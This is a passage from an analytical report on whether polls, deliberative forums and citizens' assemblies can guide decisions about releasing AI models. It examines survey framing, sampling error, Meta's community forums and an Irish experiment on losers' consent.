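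The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI under some conditions with people who would never accept it. The institute gives separate figures for "expert-level" AI, with 40% wanting a halt until it was safe and controllable and 17% wanting nobody ever to develop it. The 40% might accept a release if the evidence convinced them, so who judges the evidence matters more than the headline suggests.

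A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters agreed with the proposal in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Because the proposal combines a permanent ban with a temporary halt, the result can't show how many respondents wanted only one of them.

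### Sampling error is the smallest problem

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which covers the chance that a random sample happens to differ from the population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a particular answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the poll of 1,502 voters for Bores's organisation, the margin of error at *p* = 0.5 is about 2.5 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.5 points of the true figure.

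In practice the margin of error is wider, because some groups answer surveys less often than others and pollsters give their answers more weight, which makes the overall result less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that this weighting multiplied the variance by 1.67 in its survey of 1,320 adults in the summer of 2026. That widened the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. The same adjustment would widen the 2.5-point margin for 1,502 voters to about 3.3. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the Future of Life Institute's survey, gives a margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 people. That is the margin for a simple random sample, but the firm weighted its results, so the real margin is probably wider.

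The formula also assumes that the pollster chose people at random. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can join, and no formula can correct for the kind of person who joins them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an example from another subject. In an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% did. Careless or joking answers matter most when the true figure is near zero, so not every opt-in poll will be off by 17 points. Still, the example is a good reason to look for a second poll with a better sample before relying on an opt-in one.

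Polls also conflict on whether younger or older people are more worried about AI. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more worried than people aged 60 and over. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The two polls used different samples and questions, and it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

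### The alternatives matter more than the wording

The AI Policy Institute's survey is an unusually clear example of how much poll results depend on the answers offered. Voters chose between pairs of policies for advanced AI. A "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. "Guardrails" would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks such as bioweapons. Under "no regulation", only users would be responsible for illegal activity.

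| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

In polling by the AI Policy Institute, 63% supported a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was guardrails. The two questions described the ban in almost the same way, and the 42-point difference is ten times the survey's stated margin of error. The institute appears to have asked the same people both questions. If so, their answers were consistent, since many of them preferred guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes support for a ban as more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative". Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% when the alternative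 was a data centre without AI-specific rules to 38% when it was one with AI guardrails.

The poll that found 68% support for the Sanders/Casar bill asked about that proposal alone, so respondents had to imagine what would happen if it failed. In 2026, many of them may have imagined no federal rules at all. Some of the bill's supporters would probably have chosen something milder if the pollster had offered it.

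To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to split a sample at random and give each group a different version of the question. YouGov did this in April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, and support for a six-month pause stayed between 58% and 61% across the versions. The models have changed greatly since then, so the level of support is now only of historical interest. But the narrow range suggests that rewording a question may affect the answers less than changing the alternatives it offers.

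Wording can still have large effects when it brings in a party or a person. The AI Policy Institute's question about formal review mentioned that White House officials were considering it, and 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. Another question compared a review to the one for new drugs and offered "light-touch" oversight by the companies as the alternative. In that question, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review. The mention of Trump's White House may have put some Democrats off the first proposal, but the drug comparison and the different alternative could also explain why more of them supported the second.

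The institute's report concludes that partisan differences are "negligible" and puts the widest gap in the study at 11 points, on export controls. Its own results show gaps of 12 points on the drug-style review and 17 points on the choice between a ban and no regulation. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported the overall figure for the drug-style question, 68%, as the share who would support a formal review, although those people had chosen it over a specific alternative. The institute deserves credit for publishing the full questions, but these discrepancies show why a headline figure is a poor basis for a decision.

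Questions about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, vary in a similar way. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that just over half of voters opposed companies building it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate that they could control it. Few people would say they wanted uncontrolled AI, and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given. The institute also found that 84% agreed that Congress should ensure someone addressed "a serious risk of losing control", but the statement presented that disputed risk as fact.

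### Middle answers and trade-offs

Many people have mixed feelings about AI, which a poll can record only if it includes an answer for them. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It swapped the order of the first two answers for some respondents, since people may favour whichever comes first. Of those surveyed, 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

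Roser compared Pew's survey with four others, all with random samples. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% chose good while 55% chose harm. The positive share is 25 points higher than Pew's, about ten times the sampling error for a poll of 1,502 people. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, but that explains only part of the gap because the questions also differed. The negative shares are only three points apart. Americans were more negative than positive in all five surveys, which makes that balance one of the more trustworthy findings in this field.

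People also want things that can conflict. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, and 69% agreed that it was important for the United States to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal says the poll did not make clear how people ranked the two. Gallup asked people whether they preferred rules for AI safety and data security or faster development with fewer rules, and only 9% chose faster development. Yet 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

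An executive deciding on a release may have to rank these goals. Suppose a three-month delay for further tests would let a Chinese competitor catch up. Majorities support both goals, but a poll that asked about each one separately would not show which the public would put first. Pollsters could ask about the conflict directly, but they would have to tell respondents how likely the competitor was to catch up and how much the tests would reduce the risk, and experts disagree about both.

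A forced choice can also exaggerate agreement. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if they made mistakes. Some people would presumably have preferred a moderate pace, with companies correcting a few mistakes as they went, which is closer to how releases work.

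### How much people care

Gold reported that AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about in the poll for Bores's organisation. Four months earlier, 77% of voters in a Fox News poll had said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). The two results are compatible because people can think a problem is urgent when a pollster raises it and still care more about a dozen other issues.

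Polls that ask voters to choose from a list of issues may also understate AI's importance, because a voter who fears losing her job to AI might choose jobs or the economy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Claims Journal described AI as a key issue in the midterm elections because of local data centres and possible job losses. But data centres and job losses have little to do with whether a new model is safe to release.

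The issue's low priority among voters weakens the argument that they can control AI releases through elections. A politician who ignores what 65% of voters want on model reviews may lose few votes if almost none of them vote on that issue. It also means many respondents are giving an opinion on something they have barely thought about. That is no reason to disregard them, since people have interests in matters they rarely think about, but it makes their answers more likely to depend on what the question brings to mind.

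### Opinion in other countries

Almost all of these polls are American, and American opinion is unusual. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 of them, a majority of adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Leaving out people who had never heard of AI probably makes the results somewhat more favourable, and people who feel positive about AI may still want checks on how companies release it. Even so, these results differ sharply from Pew's 9%.

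These differences matter for release because companies sell the same models in many countries. A rule based on American opinion would tend to be cautious, while one based on the average of Gallup's 37 countries might tend to be permissive. Larger samples would not resolve that disagreement, because someone would still have to decide which countries' opinions counted.

### How easily opinion moves

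American opinion on AI usually changes slowly. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 52%. Gallup found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after two years of gradual improvement.

Deliberate persuasion can work much faster. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an experiment with 3,160 participants. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up shifted opinion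 by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which it argued openly.

The experiment was about economic policy, so the figures may not carry over to AI. The small effect of covert persuasion suggests that a company would struggle to change public opinion about its next release by quietly adjusting its chatbot. The large effect of open persuasion is more worrying for anyone who wants polls to guide releases. A shift of 21 points could turn a 60% majority for delay into a 39% minority, and a company with a billion-dollar launch at stake would have a strong incentive to have its chatbot argue openly against delay.

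But a person who changes her mind after hearing an argument may have heard a good reason for the first time rather than been fooled. Supporters of public deliberation hope for this kind of learning. The experiment is troubling because participants heard one very skilled advocate and no opponent. If a poll carried weight in release decisions, both sides would need a fair chance to reach the people who might answer it.

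### Which release questions a poll can answer

Polls are most useful for broad questions about the rules. Americans clearly favour compulsory checks on the most capable models before release. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found at least 59% support each time, and Verasight and Quinnipiac found large majorities for similar ideas using different questions. The majority would probably shrink if people had to accept a specific drawback, as Demand Progress's 57% suggests, but there is little sign that it would disappear. A legislature could reasonably rely on this finding when deciding whether to make reviews mandatory, but not as evidence that the public wants a say of its own, since nearly all these questions offered control by government or independent experts.

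Polls can also help decide what a review should look for. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans, according to Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university. A regulator with a limited testing budget might take that into account, though public worry is a poor guide to which dangers are most likely.

A poll about a particular model could be done fast enough, since the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 people in two days, but respondents would lack information. If a pollster had asked in June 2026 whether OpenAI should release GPT-5.6 to everyone, most respondents would have known nothing about the model, so the pollster would have had to describe it. "It can help criminals find flaws in hospital software" and "it can help hospitals find flaws in their software" could both be true, and the choice between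 them might decide the result. The most relevant test results might also be confidential.

The pollster would also have to choose the options. If the poll asked only whether to release the model, people would compare release with whatever alternative they imagined, which is the same problem as with the ban. Asking them to rank several options, from a limited preview to published weights, would be more informative, but people would need to understand how the options differ.

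Polls are only partly useful for setting the acceptable level of risk. They can show that people want AI to meet standards like those for medicines, as about three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents did, but they are much less likely to produce a useful numerical limit. Respondents may have no settled view on whether a 3 in 10,000 yearly chance of a deadly cyberattack is acceptable when 1 in 10,000 would be, and their answers might depend on whether the pollster described the increase as "three times the risk" or "two extra chances in 10,000".

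## What people conclude after learning and discussing

Researchers have tried to improve on ordinary polls by first giving people information, and sometimes a weekend to discuss it and question experts. Most of this work has been about rules for AI, chatbot behaviour and local government's use of AI, not the release of a particular model.

### A survey with a briefing

The cheapest way to inform respondents is to put the information in the questionnaire, as the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation does. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text of a survey of about 20 minutes that 1,202 adults took in July and August 2025. Respondents read about what AI programs do, their benefits and the harms they have caused. For most of the proposals, they then read arguments on both sides and rated how convincing each one was before giving their own verdict.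 Experts from each side of the debate checked the material, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

One proposal would require tests before release. The government, or an independent tester it had verified, would examine any new AI program meant for decisions that significantly affect people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. A program that failed would not be approved for general use. After reading five arguments for the proposal and five against, 79% of respondents favoured it and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

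Most respondents also found the objections to testing convincing. Each argument against it convinced between 59% and 69% of them, compared with 77% to 84% for each argument in favour. The most convincing objection was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. The first argument in favour convinced 83% and the first argument against convinced 60%, so at least 43% must have been convinced by both. In a release from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), its director, Steven Kull, said the public was "wary of government regulation" but even more wary of unconstrained AI.

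The 79% figure overstates people's enthusiasm. When the programme asked them to rate how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", 70% chose a number above 5. So at least nine percentage points of the support came from people who found the proposal just tolerable or worse.

It is hard to tell how much the briefing mattered, because the programme asked people for a verdict only at the end. A rough comparison is an ordinary poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 77% of respondents who took a side supported a formal safety review for advanced models. Support was almost the same in Maryland's survey, where people could choose only "favor" or "oppose". The two questions covered different things, but the similarity suggests that support for testing before release does not depend on people being unaware of the objections.

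The proposal does not fit frontier models well. Its tests would check for illegal behaviour, bias and weak data security, but not for help with biological weapons or loss of control. A company that releases a general-purpose model may also not know whether a bank will later use it to judge loan applications. The Program for Public Consultation's newer report, *Common Ground 2026* (2026), is slightly more relevant to frontier models. In it, 77% of Americans wanted their country to work towards an international treaty on "large-scale AI programs", 80% wanted a federal agency to monitor new AI, and 78% wanted tests before release for programs that make important decisions. Support for those tests ranged from 71% to 85% across 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts.

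Both rounds recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join, and fewer than one in ten of the people approached took part. Respondents also read the briefing alone, so they couldn't ask what "best practices" meant or point out a problem missing from the text.

### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll adds conversation to a survey. James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University runs these polls, and its largest body of work on AI is a series of "Community Forums" for Meta. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 forum on AI chatbots in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

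The polling firm YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, recording their opinions and asking whether they would like to join an online discussion. About a third said yes. YouGov invited 3,974 of them to the forum and assigned another 1,502 to a control group, which would answer the same questions twice without any discussion.

Participants received briefing material, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend they met by video in small groups. Software ran the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had been silent, stepping in when someone was rude and moving the group through the agenda. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with differing views. After several rounds, everyone answered the original questions again on their own. Nobody had to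 reach agreement, and the groups did not write anything together.

The control group is there because opinions can change for other reasons. A scandal about chatbots in the news that month might have moved everyone. The researchers therefore subtracted the change among the controls from the change among the participants:

$$\text{effect} = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

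One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. American participants' average rating of it fell by 0.97 points, but the average also fell by nearly 0.4 points in the control group, whose members had not discussed anything. Subtracting the control group's drop, which was well over a third the size of the participants' drop, leaves an effect of about 0.6 points.

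The comparison between participants and controls isn't perfect. Only 39% of the people YouGov invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend is a bigger commitment than completing a survey, so the participants were probably more interested in AI, and more willing to talk to strangers, than the controls. In some cases the two groups also started with different opinions. Before the forum, for example, German participants were almost a point less favourable than German controls towards chatbots that use people's online activity. Subtracting the controls' change removes the starting difference, but the two groups' opinions might still have changed by different amounts without the forum.

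### What changed in Meta's forums

Meta (2026) has held or joined six forums since 2022.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | Climate misinformation |
| December 2022 | 32 countries | 6,488 | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for AI chatbots |
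| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How AI agents should behave towards users |
| November 2025 | United States | 319 | AI glasses and other wearables |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | AI agents, with five other companies |

The 2023 forum changed some opinions, but in most comparisons there was no clear difference between participants, who had spent a weekend on the questions, and controls. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 questions in each of the four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Eleven of the 30 were in Spain and only four were in the United States. Broxmeyer (2024) emphasises shifts of up to 20.5% in Meta's own account, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*.

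Opinions changed most clearly on consent. The share of American participants who opposed letting a chatbot use past conversations without informing the user rose from 36% before the discussions to 52% afterwards. In all four countries, large majorities accepted a chatbot using past conversations if it informed people and let them delete their history. A yes-or-no poll question about privacy would not have shown this sensible distinction.

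Differences between countries mostly remained after deliberation. At the start, 70% of Brazilians and 33% of Germans favoured letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise their answers. At the end, 65% and 32% did, a gap of 33 points. Chang and colleagues did find that gaps between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed, which is the kind of convergence that supporters of deliberation sometimes hope for. But a company that set one personalisation rule for both countries would have disappointed people in one of them, and the same could easily happen with a decision about releasing a model.

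Participants also became more positive about AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared ten national samples from the forums of 2023 to 2025. In every sample, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation. It rose by 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. Among Americans in 2025, it rose from 38% to 47%.

There are innocent explanations for this. People often fear what they don't know, and many of the 2023 participants first tried a chatbot around the time of the forum. The figures also don't subtract any change in the control group. Still, a company that sells AI paid for the forum and chose its subject, and participants liked AI more afterward. Outside vetting of the briefing material reduces the risk of bias in the forum's answers, but has less effect on which questions it was asked. Those questions were about how chatbots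 should treat their users, which assumes that the chatbots will be released.

Some of the changes in support come from people who had no opinion before. At the forum on AI glasses, support for letting governments decide how people may use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%. Opposition hardly changed, and the share who gave no answer fell from 11% to 3%. The average rating barely moved. Few people seem to have changed their minds, so it would be misleading to call the seven-point rise a swing towards regulation.

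The same forum also asked who should decide. Support for having no rules in public fell from 36% to 24%, but only 24% wanted companies to set the rules, and participants distrusted the government's motives and competence. The most popular answer, at 68%, was that people should decide for themselves, guided by social norms. In workplaces and schools, 80% wanted the institution to decide. People can apparently want rules while disliking most of those who could make them. Participants could leave the use of glasses to individual choice, but individuals can't choose whether criminals will have access to a model that finds software flaws.

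### From forum to decision

Meta says its forums inform its products and policies. Its best example comes from the 2022 forum on virtual worlds, which it credits with a "direct role" in the introduction of mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces. The tool is a concrete change, but the only evidence that the forum contributed to it is Meta's word. After the chatbot forum, Broxmeyer wrote that teams had been reviewing the findings because they could "help plan for future work". Meta says its forums often address long-term questions, so their effects can take time and spread over many decisions. This may be true, but it makes the forums' influence almost impossible to check. Ovadya and colleagues place the forums at Level 1, where the public informs a decision that the company makes, and this seems right.

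The later forum on AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, involved Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of work the company was already doing. Such advice is easy for a company to welcome, and a forum that told it to hold back a product that was ready to sell would be a harder test.

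Meta looks for forum questions that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", which fits a rule about acceptable risk much better than a decision about one model. Speed is another obstacle to holding a forum on a single release. The chatbot forum met on October 28 and 29, 2023, and Stanford published its results in April 2024, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to approval for a broad launch within weeks. The second survey's results are available as soon as participants complete it, so an organiser with a panel and briefing template ready could work much faster, but nobody has shown that a forum can be run well in the time a release allows.

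### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Like a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly starts with random selection, balanced information and expert speakers. But it is usually smaller and lasts longer, and its members have to produce recommendations together. They propose them, argue over the wording, drop or merge some, and vote on the rest. The result goes to the authority that set up the assembly. Ireland has used assemblies for difficult subjects, including before its national decisions on same-sex marriage and abortion.

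Some local governments in Washington state had already been using AI without clear policies. In Snohomish County, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to work out how their local government should use it, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They discussed accuracy, bias, transparency, the environmental impact of data centres and how AI might improve county services. They spent more than 1,000 hours on this in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

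At least 16 proposals therefore failed to get that consensus, which is a good sign, since an assembly that approves everything may not have deliberated carefully. The county had invited residents to help shape its policy but didn't give them control of it. A county is also a simpler sponsor for an assembly than an AI company would be. Its government was deciding about its own use of AI, on behalf of the population the assembly came from, and could change course later. A company that releases a model affects people far outside any county and can't always reverse the decision.

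Canada's national Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression dealt with digital policy more broadly. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) reports that members recommended a digital services regulator, an office for a digital ombudsperson, transparency about algorithmic decisions, and better protection against disinformation. These proposals would mostly create institutions to oversee companies.

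Recommendations like these need somebody with the power to carry them out. Barry and colleagues contrast the Paris Citizens' Assembly, a permanent body whose members draft policy with legislators, with online participation schemes under President Obama that attracted many people but gave them little influence. They conclude that the Paris arrangement produces more durable policies. A permanent assembly would also help with AI releases because its members would already know what a jailbreak or a capability threshold is when a new model arrived. But they would gradually become less like the public they came from.

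In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose a "consent assembly", whose answer would be more like a release decision. It would decide on behalf of a population whether a company may use people's data, for example to train an AI model, and on what conditions. The reasoning carries over quite well to model releases, because individual consent is impractical when one person's data reveals things about others, and just as impractical when one company's model puts everybody at risk. But the idea is untested.

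### When a small panel starts on the wrong side

An assembly of 40 people is small enough for luck to matter. Suppose 55% of a population would delay a release and 45% would go ahead, and the organisers choose 40 people completely at random. The chance that fewer than half of them favour delay is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{19} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.55^{k}\, 0.45^{40-k} \approx 0.21$$

So about one panel in five would start with a majority that disagrees with most of the population, and another one in ten would start split 20–20. The chance of starting with such a majority falls to 13% with 100 members and to about 2% with 393, the number of Americans in Meta's chatbot forum. Their larger size gives deliberative polls an advantage over assemblies, although 393 people can't easily write a document together.

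Organisers of assemblies usually respond with stratified selection. They divide the population by characteristics such as age, sex, education and district, and give each group seats in proportion to its size. The panel then matches the population on those characteristics, but it is more likely to match on opinion only if the characteristics predict opinion. Suppose half the population lives in towns, where 75% would delay the release, and half in the country, where 35% would. Giving each half 20 seats reduces the chance of a wrong majority only from 21% to 19%. If support for delay were 95% in towns and 15% in the country, the chance would fall to 9%. Democrats and Republicans supported a formal review of advanced models almost equally in the AI Policy Institute's poll, so reserving seats for each party would have made almost no difference on that question.

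Organisers can also ask people's opinions when they recruit them and fill the seats to match public opinion. In this example, 22 of the 40 members would favour delay. This solves the problem for questions the organisers know in advance, provided they have a reliable poll from which to set the proportions. It doesn't help with the questions that members raise themselves, which are often the most useful part of an assembly.

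None of these methods fully accounts for people who decline to take part. In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, 60% of the American participants in Meta's forum had used it or a similar chatbot. The American participants were probably keener on technology than other Americans of the same age and education, and weighting by those two traits would not correct for that.

Another response is to require a two-thirds supermajority, or 27 votes out of 40, so that luck alone will rarely carry the less popular view. If members voted as soon as they arrived, a view held by 45% of the population would reach 27 votes in about one panel in 300. But the view held by the other 55% would reach 27 votes in only about one panel in 13, so more than nine panels in ten would recommend nothing. Discussion can change this, and the strong consensus in Snohomish County shows that members often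 come to agree. On closely divided questions, though, a supermajority rule mainly preserves the default outcome.

The default can determine whether a model is released. If a company needs 27 votes to release its model, 14 cautious members can stop it, but if the assembly needs 27 votes to delay the model, 14 enthusiastic members can ensure that it launches. The two rules sound equally careful but would often produce opposite results, so whoever writes the rule partly decides the outcome. A stricter requirement for release is easier to defend when the company is about to publish weights it can never recall than when it will host the model and can switch it off.

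### AI in the room

Human moderators are expensive, which limits how many people can deliberate. Stanford's software already does some of the moderating. For the forum on AI glasses, Stanford offered participants a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing material, and 57% used it. Participants still do the arguing, but a subtle slant in the chatbot's answers could shift the views of hundreds of them in the same direction.

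AI can also help write the conclusions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from participants' opinions and criticisms. Participants often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and they could still reject a draft that misrepresented them.

Anthis and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that deliberate in people's place. Each "pluralistic agent" interviews one person about a subject and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while a separate AI system drafts and revises the policy. This could give one person a say in hundreds of decisions without having to join each discussion.

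The researchers first tried this with simulated citizens, whose backgrounds an AI model had written. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the simulated citizens accepted almost any reasonable-sounding text, so every discussion ended at the first opportunity. By contrast, forty residents of Snohomish County rejected or failed to agree on at least 16 proposals, which is a reason to be cautious about using simulated citizens to represent the public.

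To create some conflict, the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget among four safety priorities. They measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched what each invented person wanted, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences would add up to 40. The match would be 100 minus half of that, or 80.

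Across 5,947 such discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, when they spoke later, and when they stated preferences as numbers. Whether they argued with logic or personal stories made no significant difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 got results closer to their person's wishes than those based on four other models. In a public process, people who knew how to instruct their agents or had access to a better model could therefore get more than their share of influence. Loud and stubborn people can also dominate human meetings, but there a moderator can at least see who they are.

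The researchers then recruited 746 real people, each of whom tried three methods: joining a discussion themselves, having an agent represent them, and being interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the policy. Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6 for direct participation, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system. Participants rated the first two about equally fair. The abstract reports that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the 1-to-10 scale, agents closed a little over half the gap.

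Even the people who took part themselves talked only to four AI agents and no other humans, so the experiment did not compare agents with anything like a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to imagine that comparison, they split evenly. One participant complained that the agent "was steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system. Participants also changed their own budgets less when an agent spoke for them, by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. The difference is small, but it points to a real loss if the purpose of deliberation is for people to learn and reconsider, because an agent can't do that for them.

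Barry and Gubbels, in the collection by Barry and colleagues, object to simulations that replace citizens' voices with an algorithm's version of them. Their objection is strongest when a simulated citizen isn't based on a real person. A simulated public might help a company find weak points in a briefing before real people read it. But it cannot consent to a risk, because it won't bear any, and its opinions come from a model that an AI company trained.

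Agents have one advantage over assemblies in release decisions. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss private information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. An agent could in principle read the full results of a dangerous-capability test, weigh them as the person it represents would, and never reveal them. But that person would have to trust the agent's verdict without seeing the reasons for it, and could not tell if the agent had misrepresented her views. The problem would be worse if the company that wanted to release the model had also supplied the agents.

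## Whether public participation makes a decision more acceptable

Only a few people can take part in a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll, but everyone else has to live with the decision. Supporters of these mini-publics expect other people to accept the decision more readily because ordinary citizens like them helped to make it. Whether citizens' involvement makes a decision rightful is a moral question, but researchers can test whether it makes people see the decision as rightful, and several have.

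The experiments on this question focus on people who don't get the outcome they wanted, since people who do get it usually accept the decision whoever made it. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent". Any contested decision about releasing an AI model would need some of this consent, because if the company goes ahead, people who wanted it to wait still bear the risk, and if it waits, people who hoped to use the model have to do without.

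### An Irish experiment on losing

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran their experiment in Ireland, where several official citizens' assemblies have made the idea familiar. They asked 1,309 adults whether the country should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, funded by higher taxes and replacing most other benefits. Each person then read an invented account of how Ireland had decided. The researchers randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision, and whether a citizens' assembly had first recommended the same thing, recommended the opposite, or not met. Supporters of the basic income always read that Ireland had rejected it, and opponents always read that Ireland had adopted it.

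People then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result, each from 0 to 10. The regression results give these averages for the six groups:

| Citizens' assembly | Final decision by | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Parliament | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Recommended the same | Parliament | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Recommended the opposite | Parliament | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| None | Referendum | 6.3 | 6.8 |
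| Recommended the same | Referendum | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Recommended the opposite | Referendum | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Overall, an assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.7 points and acceptance by about 0.4. These are modest gains, equal to 27% and 14% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. A referendum raised both by at least twice as much. People thought a referendum without an assembly was fairer than a parliamentary vote that followed an assembly's advice.

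Acceptance rose by 0.58 points when the final decision matched the assembly's recommendation. When parliament or the voters overruled the assembly, acceptance rose by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. People were no less willing to accept the result when the assembly was overruled than if no assembly had met, and whether parliament or the voters overruled it made no clear difference.

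Everyone in the experiment read about a decision that went against their own view, so whenever the decision followed the assembly's advice, the assembly had disagreed with them too. People accepted the decision more readily when this group of ordinary citizens had disagreed with them, but hardly more readily when it had agreed with them and been overruled. They may have respected the citizens' judgement. They may also have concluded that their own view was less popular than they had thought, in which case an opinion poll might have had the same effect. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

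Governments often ignore the advice they ask for. Germann and colleagues cite the French citizens' convention on climate, whose recommendations the government mostly did not adopt as written. It rejected 53% of them and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. The Irish evidence suggests that a company would gain very little acceptance from consulting an assembly on a release and then overruling it.

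The gains in Ireland came from people with low trust in politicians. It is unclear whether an assembly would work the same way on people who distrust a technology company, though the result is promising for AI because trust in politicians is low there too. Many Irish voters also already knew about citizens' assemblies. In an earlier survey, about two-thirds had heard of their national one and around half could identify its main features. Americans who first heard of the idea in a news story about an AI company might well suspect a publicity exercise.

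### Finding a process fair and accepting its result

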